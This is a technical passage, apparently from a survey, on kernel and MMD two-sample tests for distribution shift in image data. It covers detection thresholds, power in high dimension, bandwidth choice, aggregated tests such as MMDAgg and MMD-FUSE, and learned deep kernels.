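These figures are orders of magnitude, because the true requirement includes constants that depend on s, d and L. The constants cancel when two separations are compared in the same dimension with s and L fixed. With s = 1, halving the separation multiplies the required sample by 8 in two dimensions and by 128 in ten. For raw photographs with 3,072 coordinates and s = 1, the prescribed κ rounds down to 1 unless n exceeds 2^1538. The whole cube is then a single cell, so the statistic for two samples of equal size is always zero.

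Arias-Castro and colleagues also give a more intuitive but weaker example of this curse of dimensionality. In 20 dimensions, the central cube that covers the middle half of every coordinate occupies about a millionth of the volume. A thousand uniform points will miss it 99.9% of the time, so no test could detect a difference confined to it. The example is weaker because such a difference would involve only about a millionth of the probability unless the density there were very high. The coin-toss bumps are a better explanation because they spread a sizeable difference over the whole cube.

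A consistent test can also need far more data than the best achievable rate requires. Gerber and colleagues examine the simplest version of a test that Paik, Celentano and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Meets Neural Networks*. This version finds the hyperplane that best separates the two samples, and it is consistent against every fixed pair of different distributions. But for some smooth pairs at distance ε, the statistic stays at the level of sampling noise until n is of order ε^(−(2 + (d+1)/s)), up to a logarithmic factor. In ten dimensions with s = 1, halving ε multiplies the required sample size by about 8,000, compared with 128 for the test that counts points in cells.

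### If the data have low intrinsic dimension

Photographs probably do not fill their 3,072 dimensions, because a few characteristics such as lighting, camera position and the orientation of the object determine most of what the pixels show. If photographs lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension d₀, the number of pixels should matter less.

Arias-Castro and colleagues confirm this when P and Q lie on the same surface. Their rates then hold with d₀ in place of d, and the user doesn't need to know the surface, because cells that contain no data contribute nothing to the statistic. But the best cell width depends on s and d₀, which the user rarely knows. They therefore run the test with widths of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and reject if any result passes a slightly raised threshold. They prove that, when s is unknown, this increases the separation needed for detection by a factor of at most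 order √(log n). They state that the procedure also adapts to unknown d₀, but leave the proof to the reader.

The number of points required is far smaller than in 3,072 dimensions, but it may still be too large. For a surface of dimension 20 and s = 1, it is 10^12. Sensor noise also varies independently from pixel to pixel, so real photographs can lie near such a surface only at scales coarser than the noise.

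Assuming that both distributions lie on the same surface is a bigger limitation. That assumption is reasonable when the proportions of cats and ships change, because the same photographs still occur, with different frequencies. But blurring every photograph may move the data to a different surface. Arias-Castro and colleagues leave that case open and expect it to require tests designed around the geometry. Total variation is of little use in that case because it can equal 1 no matter how close the two surfaces are.

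Tang and Yang (2022), in *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*, face the same obstacle when estimating a distribution on an unknown surface. The estimated surface never quite coincides with the true one, so they use a weaker distance, the largest difference in average value over a class of smooth functions. The best achievable error then depends on the surface's dimension, d₀, and not on the number of coordinates. If the functions have smoothness of at least d₀/2, the error falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. If the functions have only a bounded slope, the surface has ten dimensions and smoothness 2, and the density has smoothness 1, the error falls as n^(−1/6). Reaching an error of 0.1 then takes about a million points, ignoring constants. One could turn this into a two-sample test by estimating both distributions and comparing the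 estimates, but Tang and Yang built their estimator to prove the rate, not for practical use.

### If a weaker distance is enough

Measuring shift with a weaker distance also removes the original impossibility, with no assumption about smoothness or dimension. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the MMD between P and an archive of a billion photographs is typically at most about 0.00003. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest MMD their large-sample test can detect is of order 1/√n, or about 0.03 for n = 1,000. The detection guarantee can hold for every pair of distributions far enough apart in MMD because, at that sample size, the archive is too close to P to be covered.

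This doesn't help a user who needs a guarantee in total variation. Gerber and colleagues study the energy distance, a form of MMD whose square is twice the average distance between a point from P and a point from Q, minus the average distance between two points from P and the average distance between two points from Q. For data in a bounded region, the energy distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension. But when two densities of smoothness s in d dimensions are ε apart in total variation, their energy distance can be as small as order ε^((2s+d+1)/(2s)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In ten dimensions with s = 1, halving ε can divide the energy distance by about 90. A test based on it would then need about 8,000 times as much data, as would the search for the best flat cut.

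For a user concerned with a model's accuracy, a weaker distance may still be the right one. Suppose the labelling rule stays fixed, and the distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function in some class. If the model's probability of error, as a function of the input, is B times a function in the class, then the shift changes the overall error by at most B times the distance. But B may be huge. A classifier that is wrong exactly where sin(2πjx) is positive has an error of 50% under P and 82% under Q_j for every j, even though the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap shrinks as j grows. It would have to alternate between right and wrong j times across the range of inputs, which seems unlikely for large j, but unlabelled data cannot rule it out because they do not show where the model is wrong.

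## The kernel two-sample test

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over a class of functions defined by a kernel.

### From averages to a distance

Take a function f that turns each photograph into a number, such as its mean brightness. If the average of f differs between P and Q, the distributions differ. If it doesn't, another function might still reveal a difference. It therefore makes sense to search a whole class F of functions:

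MMD = sup over f in F of [E f(x) − E f(y)], with x drawn from P and y from Q.

The class of functions must be large enough to reveal any difference between P and Q, but small enough for samples to give a good estimate. The class of all continuous functions with values between −1 and 1 reveals any difference, but it is too large to give a good estimate. If the two samples have no photograph in common, some function in this class equals 1 on every reference photograph and −1 on every query photograph, so the estimate is 2 even if P = Q. Gretton and colleagues point out that smaller classes give familiar distances. Functions whose rises and falls add up to at most 1 give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and functions with slope at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance.

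A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two points. It equals the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ of their features, which are vectors that may have infinitely many entries. The Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

is 1 for identical photographs and approaches 0 as they become less alike, at a rate set by the width σ. Every vector f in the feature space defines a function f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. MMD uses the kernel's unit ball, which contains the functions whose vectors have length at most 1. For the Gaussian kernel these functions are smooth, because a function with sharp changes needs a longer vector.

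With this class, the search has an exact solution. The average of f under P is ⟨f, μ_P⟩, where μ_P = E φ(x) is the mean embedding of P. The difference in averages is ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩, which is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. MMD is therefore the distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, and expanding its square gives

MMD² = E k(x, x′) − 2E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. The formula adds the average similarities within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. It never requires the features themselves, so it also works for strings and graphs, for which kernels exist.

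### Two estimates and a worked example

The biased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs in the samples, including each point paired with itself. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs.

Suppose the reference sample is {0, 1}, the query sample is {2, 3} and σ = 1. The Gaussian kernel is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3.

- Within each sample, the average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803 with self-pairs and 0.607 without.
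- Between the samples, it is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222.
- The biased estimate of MMD² is 0.803 + 0.803 − 0.444 = 1.162, so the biased MMD is 1.078.
- The unbiased estimate of MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.444 = 0.769.

If the samples are instead {0, 3} and {1, 2}, the unbiased estimate is −0.124. An unbiased estimate must sometimes be negative when P = Q, because its average is zero. The biased estimate of MMD² is 0.567 for these samples. It cannot be negative because it is the squared distance between the two sample means in the kernel's feature space.

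### The witness function

The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. At a point t it is proportional to

E k(x, t) − E k(y, t),

the average similarity of t to the reference distribution minus its average similarity to the query distribution. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. For photographs, a user can rank the query sample by the estimated witness function and look at the most negative cases, which are the photographs most typical of the change.

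### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when P = Q. The polynomial kernel of degree two, which is (1 + xy)² for single numbers, is not characteristic. Its features are 1, √2·x and x², so the mean embedding depends only on the averages of x and x². Gretton and colleagues note that distributions with the same mean and variance therefore have an MMD of zero, even if their tails differ, as in the Gaussian and Laplace example.

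For photographs, this kernel compares only the means, variances and covariances of the pixels. Suppose an image has three pixels, each black or white. P is uniform over the patterns with an even number of black pixels, and Q is uniform over those with an odd number. Under both distributions, each pixel is black with probability 1/2 and any two pixels are independent. The MMD is therefore zero, although the total variation distance is 1.

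The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. For any continuous kernel that depends only on x − y, with k(x, x) = 1,

MMD² = ∫ |ψ_P(ω) − ψ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω),

where ψ_P(ω) = E exp(iω·x) is the characteristic function of P, which determines P completely, and Λ is a probability distribution over frequencies. For the Gaussian kernel, Λ is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate. It gives some weight to every range of frequencies, so any difference between P and Q makes the MMD positive. But the weight on high frequencies is tiny. For the rippled density 1 + sin(2πjx), whose total variation distance from uniform is the same for every j, the MMD from uniform with σ = 0.1 is 0.32 for j = 1 and only 0.023 for j = 10.

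### A threshold that holds for every P

Assuming P = Q, Gretton and colleagues derive a threshold for the biased MMD when both samples have size n and the kernel's values lie between 0 and K.

1. The expected value of the biased MMD² is (2/n)[E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)], which is at most 2K/n. The expected biased MMD is therefore at most √(2K/n).
2. No feature is longer than √K, so replacing one photograph changes the biased MMD by at most 2√K/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits the fluctuations of any quantity that no single data point can change by much. Here it shows that the biased MMD exceeds √(2K/n) + ε with probability at most exp(−nε²/(4K)).
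3. Setting this probability equal to α and solving for ε gives the test: reject P = Q if

biased MMD ≥ √(2K/n) · (1 + √(2 log(1/α))).

With K = 1, n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.154.

For the unbiased estimate of MMD², Hoeffding's inequality gives a threshold of (4K/√n)√(log(1/α)), which is 0.219 in the same case. The square root of the estimate must therefore exceed 0.468, about three times the threshold for the biased MMD. This ratio grows with n, because the threshold for the unbiased estimate falls as 1/√n while the square of the biased threshold falls as 1/n. At α = 0.05, the biased test has the lower threshold from n = 12 onwards. With fewer than 12 points per sample, neither test can reject, because both thresholds are above the maximum possible MMD² of 2K. A permutation test at the same level can reject with four points per sample.

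### How large an MMD the test is sure to detect

Gretton and colleagues also bound the error of the biased MMD when P and Q differ. For equal samples, the estimate is within 4√(K/n) + ε of the true MMD with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−nε²/(4K)). Choosing ε to make the probability of a miss at most β shows that the test has power at least 1 − β whenever

MMD ≥ √(2K/n)(1 + √(2 log(1/α))) + 4√(K/n) + √((4K/n) log(2/β)).

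With K = 1, n = 1,000 and α = β = 0.05, the three terms are 0.154, 0.126 and 0.121. The test will therefore raise an alarm at least 95% of the time for any P and Q with an MMD of at least 0.402.

Two refinements roughly halve this figure. The first drops the term 4√(K/n), which is unnecessary because the biased MMD is on average at least as large as the true one. The second uses the fact that the kernel is never negative, so two features are at most √(2K) apart and replacing one photograph changes the biased MMD by at most √(2K)/n. The threshold then falls to 0.122, and an MMD of 0.20 is enough for 95% power.

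This guarantee is for MMD, not total variation. MMD is at most √(2K) times the total variation distance, but it can be far smaller. The table gives the sample size at which each guarantee covers a shift, with α = β = 0.05. The first row assumes ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier, and a kernel that is 1 if two photographs have the same predicted class and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared changes in class proportions. The other rows use a Gaussian kernel, with σ = 0.1 for the ripples.

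| Shift | Total variation | MMD | n, published bound | n, refined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats rise from 10% to 30% | 0.2 | 0.21 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Ripple, j = 1 | 0.318 | 0.32 | 1,500 | 380 |
| Ripple, j = 10 | 0.318 | 0.023 | 300,000 | 74,000 |
| Replayed archive of a billion photographs | 1 | about 0.00003 | 160 billion | 40 billion |

The archive needs by far the most data, although a search for repeated photographs would find it much sooner.

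### Why these thresholds are conservative

When P = Q, the biased MMD is on average at most √(2K/n), or 0.045 for n = 1,000. The threshold of 0.154 is more than three times as high because it allows for how much the MMD could fluctuate under the worst possible P. With real distributions, it usually fluctuates less.

In the example with ten equally common classes, the biased MMD exceeds about 0.058 only 5% of the time when P = Q, and a permutation test will give a threshold close to that. The test would then detect the rise in cats with 95% power from about 150 photographs per sample, whereas the bounds in the table require 900 or 3,600.

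Gretton and colleagues found the same in experiments at α = 0.05 that compared the two bounds with a bootstrap threshold. The bootstrap resamples the pooled data, which is similar to shuffling but lacks its exact guarantee. The neural data are electrode recordings from a macaque's visual cortex with and without spikes, and the tissue data are measurements of gene activity. The last three columns show how often each test missed a real difference.

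| Data | Sample size | Dimensions | Biased MMD, bound | Unbiased MMD², bound | Unbiased MMD², bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recordings I | 4,000 | 63 | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural recordings II | 1,000 | 100 | 99.7% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Healthy and tumour tissue | 25 | 12,600 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Two cancer subtypes | 25 | 2,118 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Neither bound produced a false alarm in these experiments, and the bootstrap's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.9% to 5.4%. With 25 points per sample and K = 1, the biased MMD has a threshold of 0.975 and its largest possible value is 1.414, so the misses in the last two rows are expected. The results are less clear evidence for MMD itself, because Friedman and Rafsky's tree-based test missed at most 2.8% of the differences in any row.

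Taking the threshold from a permutation test keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but makes the detection guarantee less explicit. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) cites results that the permutation test detects every pair of distributions whose MMD is above some constant times 1/√n, and that no test can improve on this rate. The bounds are still useful when shuffling is impossible, or when a user needs a numerical value for the MMD that the test will detect.

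### Cheaper estimates and what they lose

Both estimates compare every pair of points, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 8,000 photographs each have about 128 million pairs.

The linear-time estimate of Gretton and colleagues uses each point once. It takes two reference points and two query points at a time and computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

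then averages the results over all such groups. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} there is just one group, and the estimate is 0.595. The calculation needs only a constant amount of memory, so it suits data streams. The average also has a normal limit, which gives a threshold without shuffling.

The drawback of the linear-time test is a noisier estimate. When P = Q, its standard deviation is of order 1/√n, compared with 1/n for the unbiased estimate that uses all pairs. The smallest MMD it can detect is therefore of order n^(−1/4), not n^(−1/2), and matching the full test on 1,000 points takes on the order of a million points. Both tests then need about the same number of kernel evaluations, but the full test also requires computation for resampling. This is consistent with the results of Gretton and colleagues. On three of four data sets, the linear-time test reached a given miss rate with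 much less computation by using far more data. On the fourth, the two tests needed about the same amount of computation to eliminate misses. The linear-time test makes sense when data are plentiful and computing time is scarce.

Random Fourier features approximate the kernel instead of skipping pairs. The user draws R frequencies from Λ and, for each photograph, records the cosine and sine of its inner product with each frequency. To estimate MMD², the user averages these 2R numbers within each sample, takes the squared distance between the two vectors of averages, and divides by R. In d dimensions this takes on the order of (n + m)Rd operations. Each shuffle adds little computation because the recorded numbers don't change.

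If R stays fixed, the test loses consistency even when the kernel is characteristic. Two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree over a wide range of frequencies, and all R draws may fall in that range. This agreement alone does not guarantee low power, because the statistic's fluctuations could still differ. Choi and Kim construct pairs that also match in the higher moments of the recorded numbers. They prove that for any fixed R there are infinitely many pairs against which the power ends up barely above α, no matter how much data the test has.

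The test becomes consistent again if R grows with the sample size, however slowly. R must grow faster to keep the 1/√n detection rate in MMD for every pair P and Q. Choi and Kim prove that R = n is enough, but computation time is then quadratic in n again. A smaller R can be enough if P and Q are restricted. For densities of smoothness s, the test achieves the best possible rate in L2 distance with R of order n^(4d/(4s+d)), which is less than n only if s exceeds 3d/4. In ten dimensions, that means more than seven derivatives. For two Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means, a fixed R is enough.

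Their simulations are more encouraging. With 200 frequencies, the test matched the full test's power in every setting except Gaussians in up to 2,000 dimensions, where it needed 1,000. On handwritten digits, its power was lower for images of 784 pixels than for the same images reduced to 49 pixels. At a sample size of 8,000 in one dimension, computing the statistic took 13.2 seconds with all pairs, 0.037 seconds with 200 frequencies and 0.0015 seconds with the linear-time estimate.

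### Differences to which MMD gives little weight

A change confined to a small share of the data has a small MMD. If Q = (1 − w)P + wR for some distribution R, the MMD is at most w√(2K). Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, test such a case from particle physics. The reference energies have an exponentially decaying density, and the query density has an extra bump of width 0.01 at energy 4. The largest bump they plot accounts for about 4.8% of the events, so with K = 1 the MMD is at most 0.067, less than half the distribution-free threshold for their samples of 1,000 points. They used permutation thresholds, but the MMD test still had low power against the smaller bumps.

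Let λ_l be the variance of the data along the l-th principal direction in feature space, and d_l the difference between the means along it, in standard deviations. MMD² is the sum of λ_l d_l², so a clear difference in a direction of low variance adds little to it. One remedy, used in regularised versions of the test, is to replace the weight λ_l with λ_l/(λ_l + γ), where γ is a small positive number. For example, a direction of variance 0.1 has 1,000 times the weight of one with variance 0.0001 in MMD², but only about 11 times the weight in a regularised version with γ = 0.001.

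DrMMD, a statistic of this kind, approximates the chi-squared divergence, one of the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio p/q under Q. In the bump experiment, DrMMD had the highest power of any single statistic at every bump size. In the ripple experiment, which used smooth ripples on a uniform density, ordinary MMD did best and DrMMD did nearly as well. A test that combined several statistics almost matched the best one in the ripple experiment, so it is a sensible choice when the kind of shift is unknown.

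The detection guarantee for these tests requires assumptions that the guarantee for MMD does not. Ribero and colleagues assume that the difference between the mean embeddings is smooth in a technical sense and, for most of the divergences, that the density ratio stays between two positive constants. Even under the strongest smoothness they consider, the smallest divergence the guarantee covers shrinks only as n^(−1/6), so halving it requires 64 times as much data.

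Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, also compare how the features vary. They represent each distribution by a Gaussian in feature space whose mean is the mean embedding and whose covariance is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. For a sufficiently rich kernel on a bounded domain, the two Gaussians are identical if P = Q. Otherwise they are mutually singular, which means that a single draw from either Gaussian is enough to identify, with probability 1, which one it came from. This is possible because the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. For example, a single draw with infinitely many independent Gaussian coordinates is enough to distinguish a variance of 1 from a variance of 1.01.

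Santoro and Panaretos use the relative entropy between the two Gaussians as their statistic. It is zero if P = Q and infinite otherwise, but some shifts can still go undetected because the user has to estimate the Gaussians from only n photographs. To keep the statistic finite, Santoro and Panaretos add γ to the variance in every direction. Their consistency theorem requires γ to shrink slowly enough that γ⁴n still tends to infinity. With K = 1, n = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, their bound on the estimation error is above 75, which is too large to be informative.

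They report large gains in power over existing tests, especially for weak signals and high-dimensional data, but their theory does not predict these gains. It guarantees detection when the distance between P and Q is at least Δ, where the distance is, up to a constant, the MMD for the squared kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, squaring only divides the width by √2. The required sample size grows slightly faster than 1/Δ⁴, compared with 1/MMD² for the test of Gretton and colleagues.

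## Kernel tests in high dimension and the choice of kernel

The same shift can produce a smaller MMD as the dimension of the data grows, and the choice of kernel determines how much smaller. A kernel test can therefore work less well on photographs of 3,072 numbers each than on their mean brightness, even though the dimension does not appear in the guarantees for MMD.

### A shifted Gaussian

Let P be the normal distribution N(0, I) in d dimensions and Q the same distribution moved by a vector δ, written N(δ, I). The kernel is Gaussian with width σ, also called its bandwidth. Two draws from the same distribution differ by a vector with distribution N(0, 2I), and a draw from Q differs from a draw from P by a vector with distribution N(δ, 2I). Averaging the kernel over these differences, one coordinate at a time, gives

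E k(x, x′) = E k(y, y′) = (σ²/(σ² + 2))^(d/2),

E k(x, y) = (σ²/(σ² + 2))^(d/2) · exp(−|δ|²/(2(σ² + 2))),

and therefore

MMD² = 2(σ²/(σ² + 2))^(d/2) · [1 − exp(−|δ|²/(2(σ² + 2)))].

A narrow kernel makes the first factor tiny, because hardly any two points count as similar. If the kernel is wide, a displacement of length |δ| barely changes its value, so the second factor is tiny. For a small shift in high dimension, the product is largest when σ² is about d, where it is only about |δ|²/(2.7d).

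The table uses σ² = d. One coordinate moves by 1 in the second column, and every coordinate moves by 1 in the third. The last two columns refer to the shift in one coordinate, with α = 0.05.

| d | MMD², one coordinate moves | MMD², all coordinates move | n at which the distribution-free threshold equals the MMD | n for 95% power with a permutation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 720 | about 50 |
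| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.29 | 6,500 | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.29 | 65,000 | about 320 |

The last column grows much more slowly than the one before it because the noise also shrinks as the dimension increases. When P = Q, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate of MMD² is about 0.32/n at d = 10 and 0.033/n at d = 1,000. Between those dimensions, the signal falls by a factor of 90 and the noise by a factor of 10. A permutation threshold decreases with the noise, but the distribution-free threshold stays the same.

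The size of the MMD is therefore a poor guide to power. At d = 1,000, widening the kernel to σ² = d² reduces MMD² to about 0.000001, and the distribution-free threshold would fall to that value only with 24 million points per sample. The permutation test still keeps practically the same power, because signal and noise shrink together. Narrowing the kernel does reduce power. With σ = 1, the typical similarity between two points is about exp(−1,000), so the statistic depends only on the few closest pairs.

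If the direction of δ were known, a test comparing the two samples along it would need only 22 points per sample for the same power, in any dimension. The rest of the 320 points are needed because the direction is unknown. At d = 1,000, the best test that treats all directions alike needs almost as many points as the kernel test, even when both covariance matrices are known to be I.

### Why earlier experiments looked better

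Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out to correct a belief that kernel tests work well in high dimension. They traced this belief partly to a choice that experimenters had made without discussing it, which was how the alternative changes as coordinates are added. In their 2012 paper, Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate, and the power hardly fell as the dimension grew. In another paper from the same year, on choosing kernels, Gretton and his co-authors shifted only one, and the power fell fast. The second and third columns of the table reproduce this contrast.

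Reddi and colleagues proposed keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant as the dimension grows. This divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio p/q under P, governs how hard it is to tell two known distributions apart. For the two Gaussians it equals |δ|²/2, which stays at ½ when one coordinate shifts but rises to d/2 when all of them do. So in the earlier experiments that showed little loss of power, the problem was getting easier as the dimension grew.

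Under the constant-divergence rule, power fell with dimension in every two-sample experiment and for every kernel width tried. The experiments shifted the mean of a Gaussian, shifted the mean of a Laplace distribution, and gave one coordinate a variance of 4 instead of 1. The rule is fair in that it keeps the difficulty constant for someone who knows P and Q. But the problem gets harder as coordinates are added for a user who doesn't know how P and Q differ, so the loss of power is not purely a fault of kernels.

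The belief also came from confusing estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero. The error of the estimate has a bound that doesn't depend on d, but this does little to help the test if the true MMD approaches zero as d grows.

### Which differences survive in high dimension

Changes other than a shift in the mean can be much harder to see, because in high dimension all distances look alike. At d = 1,000, the squared distance between two draws from N(0, I) is 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 90. Over such a narrow range, a Gaussian kernel of width √d is nearly a straight-line function of the squared distance. If it were exactly straight, the test would detect only differences in means, because

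2E|x − y|² − E|x − x′|² − E|y − y′|² = 2|E x − E y|².

The kernel's slight curvature also lets the test detect a difference in total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If the query photographs are noisier than the reference photographs, distances are longest within the query sample, shortest within the reference sample, and intermediate between the two samples. Because the kernel curves upwards, the average of the two within-sample similarities is slightly higher than the similarity across samples.

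Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, turn this into theorems about permutation tests with Gaussian and Laplace kernels and with the energy distance. In their setting the dimension grows while the sample sizes stay fixed or grow much more slowly, and the kernel's width grows as √d. They find that:

- the power tends to 1 if the squared difference in means or the difference in variance, averaged over coordinates, stays above zero;
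- if the squared differences in means and the differences in variance each add up to less than order √(d/(nm)), the tests lose much of their power at fixed sample sizes, and all of it when the samples grow too;
- at fixed sample sizes, whatever power remains in that case comes from differences in the covariances, and it also disappears if the squares of those differences add up to less than order d.

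Losing all power here means rejecting with probability at most α. For example, suppose a large image is divided into the triples of black and white pixels on which the polynomial kernel failed, and every triple has an even number of black pixels under P and an odd number under Q. Counting the black pixels in one triple of a single image is enough to tell P from Q. But every pair of pixels has the same joint distribution under P and Q, so by Zhu and Shao's result the Gaussian-kernel test loses all power in the limit, even though its kernel is characteristic.

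The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, can replace the Euclidean distance in the test. The statistic is then zero whenever each coordinate separately has the same distribution under P and Q, so the L1 version is weaker in low dimension. In high dimension it is stronger, because it detects any sufficiently widespread change in the distributions of single coordinates, while the Euclidean version detects only changes in their means and total variance.

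What an MMD test can detect depends heavily on the sample size relative to the dimension d. Gao and Shao show that their studentised MMD test also detects differences in covariances and higher-order features when the dimension is only moderately high. *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) summarises a theorem by Yan and Zhang that gives the boundaries. With far fewer than √d points, the test captures the means and the total variance. With more than √d but far fewer than d^(3/2) points, it captures the means and all covariances, and each further factor of d adds one order of moments. For photographs with d = 3,072, the first two boundaries are at about 55 and 170,000 points, ignoring constants, so a thousand photographs would reveal changes in covariances but not in third-order moments. With ten features, a thousand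 points would be enough to reach the fourth moments. These boundaries assume a particular model of dependence, and the effective dimension of photographs is well below 3,072.

A difference that a test detects in the limit can be hard to detect in practice. Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, drew 50 points per sample from correlated Gaussians in 50 dimensions. When every mean moved by 0.21, the MMD test had a power of 91%. When the means stayed fixed and the whole covariance matrix grew by 10%, its power was 7%, barely above the 5% level. In the second case, the similarity within one sample is higher than the similarity between samples, while the similarity within the other sample is lower. MMD adds these two deviations, which nearly cancel.

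Song and Chen measure separately how far each within-sample similarity lies from its average over all shuffles, then combine the two deviations in a quadratic form that allows for their variances and correlation. They prove that the result equals the square of the standardised MMD statistic plus a second square that responds to a difference in spread. The permutation threshold remains valid. In their simulations, the new test had much higher power against changes in variance and about the same power against changes in the mean.

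### The median heuristic

Most users set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. This rule, the median heuristic, requires no held-out data and leaves the permutation test valid. It works well for the shifted Gaussian, where the median squared distance is about 2d, close to the value of σ² that maximises the MMD. No other width gave higher power in the experiment of Reddi and colleagues.

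The heuristic fails when P and Q differ at a scale far from the typical distance between points. For the rippled density 1 + sin(2πjx) with j = 10, each ripple is 0.1 wide, while the median distance between points of the uniform distribution is 0.29. With σ = 0.29, a permutation test needs roughly 3,000 points per sample to have an even chance of detecting the ripples, compared with roughly 60 when σ = 0.01. The same problem might arise with photographs if a new camera left a fine pattern of noise in every image, because distances between photographs depend mostly on their subjects and lighting.

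Reddi and colleagues give another failure, in which both the distributions and the kernel are Laplace. The median heuristic chooses a width of order √d, and MMD² then shrinks exponentially in √d, whereas with a width of order d it shrinks only as 1/d. The cause seems to be that the heuristic uses the Euclidean distance, which is typically of order √d between points, while the kernel in their proof uses the L1 distance, which is typically of order d. The median L1 distance would have given a width of the right order.

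No single kernel width suits a difference that varies from place to place. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with nine clusters of points in the plane. The cluster centres are the same under P and Q, but under Q each outer cluster is stretched in its own way. A Gaussian kernel compares points in the same way in every cluster and direction, so a test that uses one needs many points to detect the difference.

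### Combining many kernels

An alternative to choosing one kernel width is to try many. The MMDAgg test, introduced by Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, runs one MMD test for each of L kernels and rejects P = Q if any of them rejects at a corrected level.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, runs each test at level α/L. This wastes power because tests with neighbouring kernel widths give nearly the same result, so their false alarms mostly coincide. MMDAgg instead runs each test at level u/L. To choose u, it shuffles the pooled data many times and finds the largest u for which at least one of the L tests would reject in at most a fraction α of the shuffles. If all L tests always agreed, u would be close to Lα, and each test could run at the full level α. Users can also give the kernels unequal weights. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*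 (2023) describes a variant that finds u by grid search and simulates random multipliers instead of shuffling, but its supporting theory is for large samples.

Schrab and colleagues prove that MMDAgg keeps its level at every sample size. It uses both full samples for every kernel, so no data has to be set aside for choosing one. Computing time grows with the number of kernels. In their experiments, the power didn't drop even with 12,000 kernels and was roughly the same as with the best single kernel.

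The test also has a detection guarantee if the difference p − q is smooth. The assumption is that p − q lies in a Sobolev ball, which limits how much of it can sit at high frequencies:

∫ |ξ|^(2s) |f̂(ξ)|² dξ ≤ (2π)^d R²,

where f̂ is the Fourier transform of p − q, s is the smoothness and R is the radius of the ball. The densities must also be bounded, but they may be rough as long as their difference is smooth. The best width follows from balancing two errors. Divide the Gaussian kernel by a constant so that it integrates to 1. MMD² then approximates the squared L2 distance between p and q, except that smoothing hides a part of order at most σ^(2s). The noise is of order 1/(nσ^(d/2)). The two are equal when σ is of order n^(−2/(4s+d)), and the smallest detectable L2 distance is then of order

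n^(−2s/(4s+d)).

This is the best possible rate, and counting points in cells also achieves it. Combining many kernel widths removes the need to know s, but it reduces the effective sample size by a factor of log log n, which is about 2.6 for a million points. The rate is still far too slow to help with raw pixels.

*MMD-FUSE* (2023), by Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, combines the kernels inside the statistic instead of combining their verdicts. For each kernel it divides the estimate of MMD² by the root mean square of the kernel's values over the pool, which puts all kernels on one scale. It then takes a soft maximum of the results T₁, …, T_L,

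(1/λ) log[(1/L)(exp(λT₁) + … + exp(λT_L))],

where λ is a positive number and the kernels may again have unequal weights. A small λ gives roughly the average, and a large λ gives nearly the maximum. One permutation test on this single number sets the threshold, so the method needs no correction for multiple tests and no split.

*Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that a regularised MMD test also achieves the best rate over Sobolev balls with a fixed width instead of a shrinking one, provided the kernel's weight on high frequencies falls slowly enough, as it does for Laplace kernels. A test that combines a grid of widths with a grid of regularisation strengths is again optimal up to a log log factor.

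### Deep kernels

MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE usually search among simple kernels, which compare raw pixels. Liu and colleagues instead learn the kernel with a neural network φ that turns each photograph into a list of features. Their kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y),

where κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels and ε is a small positive number. Without the ε, the kernel might not be characteristic, because φ could give different photographs the same features. The factor q keeps very different photographs from counting as similar during training.

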